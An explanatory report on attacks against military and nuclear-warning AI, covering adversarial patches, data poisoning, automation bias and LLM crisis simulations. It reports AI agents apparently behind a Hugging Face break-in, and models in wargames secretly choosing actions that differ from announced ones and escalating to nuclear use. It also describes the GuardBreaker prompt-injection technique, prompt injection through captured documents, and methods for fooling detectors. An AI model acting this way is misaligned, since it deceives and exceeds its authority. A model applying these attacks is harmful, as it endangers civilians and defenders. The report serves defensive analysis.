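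On 6 July 2026, operators launched a Russian drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, with no radio link and without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks and exploded nearby, killing three civilians.

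Other systems propose targets for people to approve. The American military's Maven, built by Palantir, searches battlefield data for patterns and helps commanders decide what to strike. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an officer at an exercise in Morocco says one decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire.

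Maven's users can question it in plain English through Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' sources. The Pentagon also offers commercial language models on a platform called GenAI.mil. These models search and summarise information, but some companies want to give them more authority. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a trial by the startup Scout AI. A large model planned the mission and passed orders to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, which found and blew up a truck without further human intervention. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development.

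| Use | What the AI does | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Marks possible vehicles or people | A soldier |
| Guidance in the last part of flight | Holds the lock and steers | The drone's operator |
| Target ranking | Proposes targets in order of priority | A person who approves or rejects them |
| Language models in planning | Search and summarise data | Commanders |
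| Autonomous attack drones | Find an object of a chosen type and fly into it | The software, in an area that people chose |

### Decoys, old and new

In 1944 the Allies set up inflatable tanks in England to convince the Germans that the invasion of France would come at the Pas de Calais, not Normandy. Comiter compares this to attacks on AI, because German analysts looked for the shapes of tanks in aerial photographs much as a recognition program does. Historians give more of the credit to double agents and fake radio traffic, which matters for the comparison because an attacker who fools only the camera leaves the enemy's other sources of intelligence intact.

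Decoys still work on people. In 2022, Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of rocket launchers in Ukraine, according to the Washington Post. Unlike these decoys, a pattern designed to fool an AI doesn't have to look real to a person. A soldier might see a tank painted with such a pattern as a tank with strange paint, so a person looking at the same picture as the AI would often catch the trick.

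Deceiving AI has a different advantage, because one trick may fool every copy of a model. Suppose a disguised tank has an even chance of getting past any one analyst or drone. If ten analysts judged it independently, all ten would miss it about once in 1,000 attempts. But the errors of ten drones carrying the same model are not independent, and if the drones saw the tank from similar angles and in similar light, all ten might miss it nearly half the time.

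Comiter expects armed forces to share training data widely because it is expensive to collect. A single theft of that data could then help an enemy find weaknesses in many systems. He also expects attackers to save their best attacks for extremely important situations, so defenders might get no warning.

Saving a trick has a drawback that Comiter does not discuss. The defenders may update the model in the meantime and remove the weakness by accident, and the attacker can't check whether it still exists without risking discovery. Once the defenders discover the trick, they can retrain the model and send the correction to every copy, whereas the Germans in 1944 would have had to warn every analyst.

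### How well do such tricks work outdoors?

Patterns that fool AI usually work less well in the field than on a computer. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt to hide its wearer from a common program for detecting people. The pattern worked 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% of the time when somebody wore the shirt.

Thermal cameras respond to heat, so ordinary printed colours do little against them. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, had people hold a board fitted with warm bulbs. The board lowered the detector's average precision, a measure of both missed people and false detections, by 34%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15%, so covering part of the person accounted for more than two-fifths of the effect.

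Adding a second sensor makes the attack harder but not impossible. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei et al., 2023) describes a single patch designed to fool an ordinary camera and a thermal camera together. It reports success rates of 73% against one type of detector and 69% against another, and says the patch also worked on real people at various distances and angles. All three teams attacked civilian detection programs, with no enemy moving or shooting.

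Distance is a more serious problem on a battlefield. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a one-metre pattern fills about 166 pixels across at 10 metres, but only about three at 500 metres, the distance in Ukraine's test. The camera then records too little of the pattern's detail for a program to respond to it. A zoom lens would record more, and a pattern might still break the drone's lock as the drone came closer. A flat pattern also appears only half as wide when the camera is 60 degrees off to one side, and a tank crew doesn't know which direction the drone will come from.

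In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from American military AI. They concluded that many are not feasible in real operations, because the attacker needs to know too much about the system and has no practical way to deliver the attack. Traditional concealment can also be cheaper.

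Attackers may learn part of what they need to know from captured weapons. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read its recognition code. An army that recovered a complete recognition model could test disguises against it in a workshop until one worked. Encrypting the model would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for investigators to find out why a drone had struck a particular building.

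Residents of Zaporizhzhia have started covering gas tanks with plastic sheets to stop drones from recognising them, according to the Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. This is also an input attack, though a justified one. It isn't clear whether the sheets help.

### What the US military has tested

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on such attacks. The older one, GARD, developed defences and gave researchers free software for testing them. GARD's researchers worried, for example, that the right pattern on the side of a bus full of passengers might make the bus look like a tank to an AI, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue*.

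GARD's researchers also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. They found it very difficult to keep a pattern effective as distance, light and angle changed, but some patterns still made detection programs report objects that weren't there.

DARPA's *SABER* page, on the newer programme, says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most earlier demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. SABER is meant to reduce the uncertainty about these risks by paying specialists to attack self-driving military vehicles, and later drones, in realistic exercises.

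The attackers in SABER must deal with more than one sensor. The ground vehicles have cameras and lidar, while the drones have ordinary and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The attackers may also find easier targets than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, lists the sensors, the data links and the surroundings among the weak points.

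SABER does not appear to have published any results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for ground vehicles before the drone exercises, which would begin in about March 2027 if the work started with that contract.

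### A force that cannot see the enemy

An attacker could stop a force's recognition program from detecting targets by using an input attack, such as a disguise, or by poisoning the data the program learns from. Comiter gives the example of a program for detecting enemy aircraft that has been poisoned to ignore certain types. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), a captain in the US Army Reserve claims that armed forces rarely use published methods for detecting attacks on AI. He relies on academic work on backdoors and gives no example from a military system.

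Attacks that blind an AI system could do the most damage in the least time when the system guides air defence against drones. Suppose 200 drones attack a port and the defence normally stops 90% of them, letting 20 through. If a disguise lowers that share to 60%, 80 get through. The operators may have only seconds to notice. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, an executive at a company that makes counter-drone weapons, eventually wants people to start the process and then stay out of it.

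The damage is limited because armies rarely rely on one kind of sensor. Changing a drone's paint doesn't hide it from radar, and a lookout can hear its engine. The defenders would also know after the first wave that something was wrong. If the attack had to work for weeks, they would have time to retrain the model or go back to older methods.

### Strikes on civilians and friendly troops

*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) tells a fictional story in which an enemy makes an American brigade's targeting program mistake grenade flashes for cannon fire. The brigade's tanks fire on their own side from two miles away, and six soldiers die. The brigade also loses five tanks and five fighting vehicles but wins the battle. The story is based on a real friendly-fire incident in which the tanks had no AI.

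Even without an attack, a wrong target can pass through an AI-assisted system. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an American strike on a school in Iran. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people checking it missed the error. Nobody has alleged that an enemy tampered with the data. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime.

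An attacker could produce the same kind of error by breaking into a target database and changing an entry. Prompt injection through a captured document might make a language model's summary omit that a barracks had become a school, though most attempts on commercial models failed in the contest described earlier. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* also cites attempts by a pro-Russian network of websites to feed propaganda to commercial models.

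Few governments would want to trick an enemy into bombing civilians on their own side, even if the bombing lost the enemy support abroad. Making the enemy fire on its own troops or allies is a more obvious aim. Each false target normally leads to one strike, which limits the harm, but it could grow quickly if commanders approved long lists of targets at once, or if many drones carried the same altered model.

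### Weapons that stop working

An attacker could disable weapons with a backdoor planted at a supplier, a corrupted update or an input that overloads their computers. The US Air Force plans to have more than 150 uncrewed jets by the end of the decade and can load new tactics into them as software. If they ran the same program, one corrupted update could ground them all.

One of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' programs during a flight, according to Hindustan Times. A second program is a good fallback if it doesn't share the first one's flaw and the attacker hasn't disabled the switch. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the country was buying several dozen Ukrainian-made AI systems. With that many, a single flaw would be unlikely to stop them all.

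An ally could also switch a weapon off or refuse to repair it. Cole and Wilkinson report that British officials worry about a "kill switch" in the American technology on which their forces depend. Something similar happened to Russian troops in February 2026, when SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals they were using without permission. The Russians adapted by making more use of drones that relay each other's signals. Although this was not an attack on AI, an army that lost an AI system may adapt in a similar way, so an enemy would need to exploit the failure before the other side found a substitute.

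### When soldiers stop trusting the AI

An attacker could put an AI out of use by making it fail a few times, if those failures persuade its owners to switch it off. Comiter expects that a force might have to shut down or retrain any system whose data an enemy had accessed. False rumours of tampering might have a similar effect. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that even the perception that British military AI is vulnerable would weaken Britain's credibility with enemies and allies.

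A force that gave up the AI would mostly lose speed. In ten hours, the team in Morocco could make 200 decisions at three minutes each, but only four at two and a half hours each. These figures come from one officer's account of one drill, and a larger staff could work on several targets at once. Still, a force that suddenly slowed down this much could lose to an enemy that hadn't.

The force could keep fighting without its AI if its members still knew how. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of how commanders direct their forces, recommends that personnel keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work when systems fail. Armies practise without satellite navigation for the same reason.

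### Does human approval contain the damage?

Defenders of military AI often point out that a person makes the final decision. This protection can be strong. If a pattern makes an AI take a bus for a tank, an officer watching the video will probably see a bus. For attacks that create false targets, a simple formula gives the number of wrong strikes:

wrong strikes = targets proposed × share that are false × share of false targets that people miss

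Suppose the AI proposes 200 targets a day and an attacker has made 5% of them, or ten, false. If people catch nine of the ten, one wrong strike goes ahead each day, and if they catch only half, five do.

Evidence on **automation bias**, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, makes the second case plausible. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without any aid.

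Soldiers have more training than students, but they can make similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the British plane as an enemy missile, and the crew had little time to question the classification. The Patriot did not use modern AI, and no enemy had interfered with it.

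A long list of targets also creates time pressure. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Israel's military denies that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Training seems to help people avoid trusting AI too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, more so than those who knew the most. Waltzman and Szayna recommend continuously showing operators what the system is doing and having them interact with it regularly, so that they don't develop a false sense of security.

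The value of human approval depends heavily on what the person can see. An officer who can only check a target against the same corrupted database the AI used needs separate evidence, such as recent video or a report from troops nearby. Checking doesn't help when the AI has hidden a target, because the officer never receives it for approval. Approval therefore protects civilians much better than it protects an army from surprise.

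### Deaths and defeats

Six people die in the friendly-fire story and three died in the Zaporizhzhia strike, both far below the American state laws' threshold of 50 deaths. A single wrong strike on a crowded target could pass that threshold. In April 2022, one Russian missile killed about 60 people at Kramatorsk railway station, with no known involvement of AI. Reaching 1,000 deaths would be much harder. At six deaths per strike, it would take 167 wrong strikes, and somebody would probably stop the system before then, unless the strikes all happened within minutes or the commanders didn't care who died.

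How much an attack affects a war has little to do with how many people it kills. In Waltzman and Szayna's story, the brigade loses five of the roughly 90 tanks in an American armoured brigade, a painful loss that doesn't change the result. An attack that blinded a country's air defences for one night might kill fewer people directly, yet let an enemy destroy that country's aircraft on the ground. An attack on AI could decide a battle only if it succeeded at the right moment, against a force with no ready substitute for the AI, while the enemy had troops or missiles waiting to take advantage. A state preparing an invasion could arrange the timing and the troops, so the side under attack mainly controls whether it has a substitute.

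## Could an attack on AI for intelligence, command or nuclear warning start or widen a war?

AI can influence a government's decision to fight by helping leaders judge whether an enemy is about to attack. An error in that judgement could start a war that neither side wanted, or widen one already under way. The stakes are highest between nuclear powers, because a single nuclear weapon exploding over a large city could kill more than 100,000 people.

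The argument that an attack on AI could start or widen a war has four premises: AI filters or combines the information that leaders see, an enemy or a third party can corrupt that information, leaders act before anybody finds the error, and the other side responds with force. If any premise is false, the attack may cause alarm without starting or widening a war.

### Does AI shape what leaders see?

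Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people through which leaders learn of a nuclear attack and order a response. By some estimates, the American network has more than 200 separate systems (Institute for Security and Technology, *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems*, 2025). *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2025) lists three existing or possible uses of AI in these networks: detecting attacks, guiding weapons to their targets, and analysing data for the people who decide. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the United States will probably use AI first in early-warning sensors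 and decision-support tools.

There is little public evidence that nuclear forces already use AI for intelligence, command or warning. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (The News, 2026), an account of SIPRI's latest yearbook, reports that experts think these forces use AI only for support tasks such as maintenance and monitoring. But leaders in a crisis also rely on information from outside the nuclear network. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence work could give them false confidence in what they know. The American military already uses an AI system, Maven, to search battlefield data, so the evidence that AI is in use is stronger for intelligence and conventional command than for nuclear warning.

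### Who could corrupt it, and why would they?

Governments have worried about hackers breaking into nuclear systems for more than 40 years. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, President Reagan ordered the Pentagon's first study of the problem because of the film *WarGames*. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board still found American military systems vulnerable to cyberattack, as Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note in a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. AI adds the risk of data poisoning. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a decision-support system's advice, and that users might not notice because they can't see how the system reached its conclusions.

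The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that covertly controlling a nuclear network from outside is extremely hard. The attacker would need to get into secret, specialised systems and could not rehearse on them first. Intelligence analysis is easier to reach because much of it draws on news reports, social media and commercial satellite pictures, where an attacker can plant false material without breaking into anything.

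The attacker also needs a motive. A state that faked its own missile attack on a rival's screens would risk a real one in return. It would have more reason to hide an attack it was about to make, so that the rival responded too late. A false alarm is more plausible as the work of a third party that wants two other countries to fight, or as an unintended result of an attack with another purpose. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND raised another possibility, that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information.

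### Would leaders act before anyone found the error?

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that time. Officers need some of that time to detect and assess the attack, so a president who wanted to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide. A missile fired between India and Pakistan could arrive in under ten minutes.

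This deadline applies only if leaders plan to **launch on warning**, which means firing before the enemy's weapons land. A country with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can wait for an explosion, which a false alarm cannot produce, and still retaliate. Su and colleagues fear that a state may adopt launch on warning if it believes its rival can use AI to find and destroy its weapons. It would then have less time to discover that an alarm was false.

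### How nuclear warning is checked

American warning satellites carry infrared sensors that can detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself, but only once it has risen above their horizon, which may take ten minutes or more for a missile from another continent. American officers look for agreement between satellites and radars before they treat an attack as confirmed, a practice called **dual phenomenology**.

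The check works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but a radar would detect no missile there. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack, which an infrared satellite would not have done.

Suppose there are two kinds of sensor, and each falsely reports an attack for ten minutes once a year, at a random time. The two false alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But if an AI program combined the sensors' reports and falsely reported an attack once a year, leaders who saw only its output would get a false alarm every year, however reliable the sensors were. An attacker would therefore gain most by corrupting the program that combines the reports.

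### What stopped the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had got into the live warning system. The air force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert within minutes.

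On 3 June 1980, US missile-warning screens showed two missiles, then about 200. A faulty computer chip was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the warning. The numbers kept changing, command posts saw different attacks, and the sensors detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

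In both years, the sensors worked properly but the computers that passed on their reports failed. People found the errors by asking the sensor sites directly. An AI program that combined warning data would occupy the same place in the chain as those computers.

Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system near Moscow reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report an attack up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Soviet radars had not confirmed the launch either. Investigators concluded that the satellites' sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

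### Would AI remove these checks or strengthen them?

A well-designed AI might have caught all three errors faster. It could compare a bright spot with thousands of earlier cloud reflections, or notice that missile counts were changing in impossible ways. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with experts, lists greater confidence in warnings as an opportunity from AI and new routes to nuclear escalation as a risk.

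But an AI could learn to recognise false alarms more easily than a real nuclear attack, because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Developers would have to train the AI partly on simulations, and an attacker who stole the simulations would know what the AI had been trained to recognise as an attack.

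Petrov's reasoning would give less protection against a deliberate attack than against a false alarm caused by sunlight, because an attacker who knows his story could fake 500 missiles instead of five. The 1979 alarm did look like a full-scale attack, and calls to the sensor sites showed it was false. That check would still work against a corrupted AI if people at the sites could read the raw data and report it over a separate line.

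A government would remove the check if it used AI to replace those people, or to speed up decisions so much that nobody had time to call. Automation bias could weaken the check even if the staff and the telephone line remained. The third premise therefore depends more on staffing and procedure than on the AI model. The premise would be much weaker in a country that kept the direct calls and was willing to wait.

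### Would the other side respond with force?

A false warning may lead a government to put its forces on alert, move its missiles or attack. War follows only if the other side reacts badly. Real nuclear crises are rare, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 human players, in groups that advised the leaders of a nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a group's own nuclear command was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and whether the group had a cyberweapon to use against the enemy's. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. None of the 115 groups in one scenario used them, while in another, 79 of 97 groups put nuclear forces on alert and nine used nuclear weapons. The researchers saw a greater danger in groups that were too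 confident in their own cyberweapons, because these groups were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. They also worried that vulnerable groups might automate the launch decision or hand it to lower-ranking officers.

Language models have been more aggressive in some simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Each model used battlefield nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other backed off only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

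This result supports the fourth premise only if governments let models decide, or if leaders follow advice from models that behave the same way. The models had nothing at stake, and most strongly preferred to win under the game's rules. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios by asking them to choose from a fixed list of actions. It put different countries in the decision-maker's role and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, but a strike less than 2% of the time. The study had no human answers for comparison, so these figures don't show whether the models were more aggressive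 than people would be.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This would make tampering harder to detect, because an officer could infer little from one alarming answer if an unaltered model also sometimes recommends a nuclear threat.

### What the simulations leave out

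Nobody attacked the models in these experiments, and no published crisis simulation appears to have included an attacker who corrupts a model's information. In a few of the tests, however, the researchers changed something that an attacker might also change.

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. The other side saw the action but did not know it was unintended. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of these the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go. GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions both times, so the accidents worsened crises that were already grave. An attacker who altered an order could worsen a crisis in the same way.

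Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The version that mentioned a strategic strike increased the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about four points for two others. The remaining five models showed no significant change. Changing the country the model advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

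*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Models received a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation between two invented countries and chose the final move from a scale whose highest step was a nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

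Wording can also reduce escalation by models. In an earlier wargame, five models ran invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to this game substantially reduced escalation.

An attacker who could insert a few sentences into a briefing would therefore have some influence over a model's advice. The framing test probably understates this influence, since the researchers did not search for the most effective wording as an attacker would. How often human leaders would follow the altered advice matters more, but none of the experiments measured it.

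### An intruder in a shared system

An attack could also start a war without falsifying anything. Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, calls **entanglement**. American warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear attacks and conventional missiles. An enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to hack the satellites' data network to help its conventional missiles get through.

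If American technicians found this intruder during a crisis, computer records might show what the intruder had done, but not what the intruder planned to do next. The same access would be useful for spying, weakening conventional defences or blinding the country before a nuclear strike. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* adds that a state may not even know whether someone has attacked its systems. If American leaders assumed the worst, they might disperse their bombers and put missiles on alert. The enemy, who had only wanted to win a conventional battle, would then see what looked like preparations for a nuclear strike.

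AI makes this problem harder in two ways. If the intruder poisoned a model's training data, the defenders may not know for weeks whether they can trust the model. The intruder could also be an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for dealing with such incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the US and Chinese governments might have only minutes to decide whether the other had ordered an attack. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible.

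The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes entanglement as arguably more worrying than AI in nuclear command. But attacks on entangled forces have not led to nuclear war so far. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian nuclear warning radar in 2024 and destroyed bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons in June 2025. A Russian commentator suggested responding to the second attack with nuclear weapons, but Russia did not. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia's leaders might have reacted differently if they had thought the United States was responsible.

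Fear of a hacked command system did not push human players to strike first, which is also evidence against a rapid slide into war. The Atlantic Council similarly expects escalation to depend on an attack's effects, not on whether it involves AI. The most plausible danger from an intruder is therefore that both sides raise their alert levels, which leaves less room for error if something else goes wrong.

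### Months of bad intelligence

A corrupted warning system causes an alarm that people can investigate. Corrupted intelligence analysis may never cause one, because each false report looks ordinary.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is preparing to invade. Each month, an attacker makes the government's AI falsely report a sign, such as unusual fuel purchases, that would be twice as likely if the neighbour were preparing than if it were not. The first report raises the estimate to 18%, which worries few people. After four months the estimate is 64%, and the government may be moving troops to the border. All four signs came from one corrupted source, but the calculation is correct only if they are genuine and independent.

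The neighbour could use the same method in reverse, suppressing real signs to keep the estimate low while it prepared to invade. An attacker might also target slower decisions, such as which weapons to buy or which ally to trust. That could waste years of spending or break an alliance without causing any deaths.

The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the early 1980s, though nobody had attacked its systems. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Some sent alarming reports that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet strength with America's. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, the model put Soviet strength in 1984 at 45% of the American level, close to the 40% that the KGB considered dangerously low. No war followed, but the reports and the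 model gave Soviet leaders another reason to see ordinary Western exercises as a threat.

No attacker is publicly known to have corrupted an intelligence agency's AI in this way, although an agency that discovered such an attack would probably keep it secret. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) argues that AI-generated material could shape early assessments in a nuclear crisis. There is better evidence that false information in general is dangerous. ThePrint reported a SIPRI assessment that disinformation had helped bring India and Pakistan close to a nuclear crisis in 2025, though it deceived people directly and not through a corrupted AI.

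Slow attacks give defenders more time to find them. An AI might summarise 1,000 documents a day, with an attacker distorting five of the summaries. An analyst who compared ten random summaries a day with the originals would have a 5% chance of picking a distorted one on any day, but a 95% chance over two months. The analyst would still have to recognise the distortion, and this check wouldn't help if the attacker had planted false originals. Comparing the AI's conclusions with spies' reports, intercepted messages and allies' assessments would be a better test, unless the same AI had summarised those too.

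### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that this was the first such statement between the two countries and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

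These promises are popular because few people want AI to launch nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the American military to use AI to study how crises escalate, but still thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But a promise that a person will make the final decision doesn't protect the information behind it, so a president could keep the promise and still order a launch because a corrupted AI had falsely reported an attack.

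An earlier American policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, goes further. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons (SIPRI, 2026). The word "informing" could cover warning and intelligence, but the policy binds only the United States. Experts also still disagree about what meaningful human control requires. According to Su and colleagues, some people think a human must approve each action, while others think it is enough that a human can step in.

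Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject twice in late 2026. After their September meeting, China's account said that AI must stay under human control, and the American account announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them. In November, the American treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government has explained how this would work.

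On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 calling for human control of nuclear command systems.

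None of these commitments forbids a government from attacking another's warning system or the AI in it. Jiang wants both countries to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and Sisson wants only humans to be able to start such an attack. Both proposals would reduce the risk of an accident, but a human could still order the attack. A full ban would be hard to verify because satellites, which can count missile silos, cannot detect an intruder in a computer network.

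Direct communication is easier to agree on and would help against false alarms from any cause. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches, and that China set up a round-the-clock communications centre like those the other two have. On 11 September 2001 the American centre used its link to assure Moscow that American forces were not on alert against Russia. Such a link works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

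## What has happened so far, and how likely are the worst cases?

Researchers have attacked AI systems in many experiments, but few real attacks are on public record. None of the best-documented ones gave anyone control of a power station, a waterworks or a weapon through its AI. In 2026 attackers disrupted waterworks and ruined food in hundreds of shops by breaking into ordinary controllers rather than AI systems.

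### GuardBreaker

Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious files. In August 2026 the security company ESET reported that hackers had tried to stop such a model from finishing its analysis by exploiting its safety training. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The hackers belonged to the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 and were attacking a target in Ukraine. The group usually attacks transport and energy companies and has handed targets over to Sandworm, a team linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026).

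The hackers' file was a short program that downloaded further malware. They put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment, which is text that a computer ignores when it runs a program. They apparently hoped that a model reading the file would refuse the request and stop before it examined the malicious code. Unlike most prompt injections, which require the model to obey the attacker, GuardBreaker requires only a refusal, so a model that refuses readily may be easier to stop.

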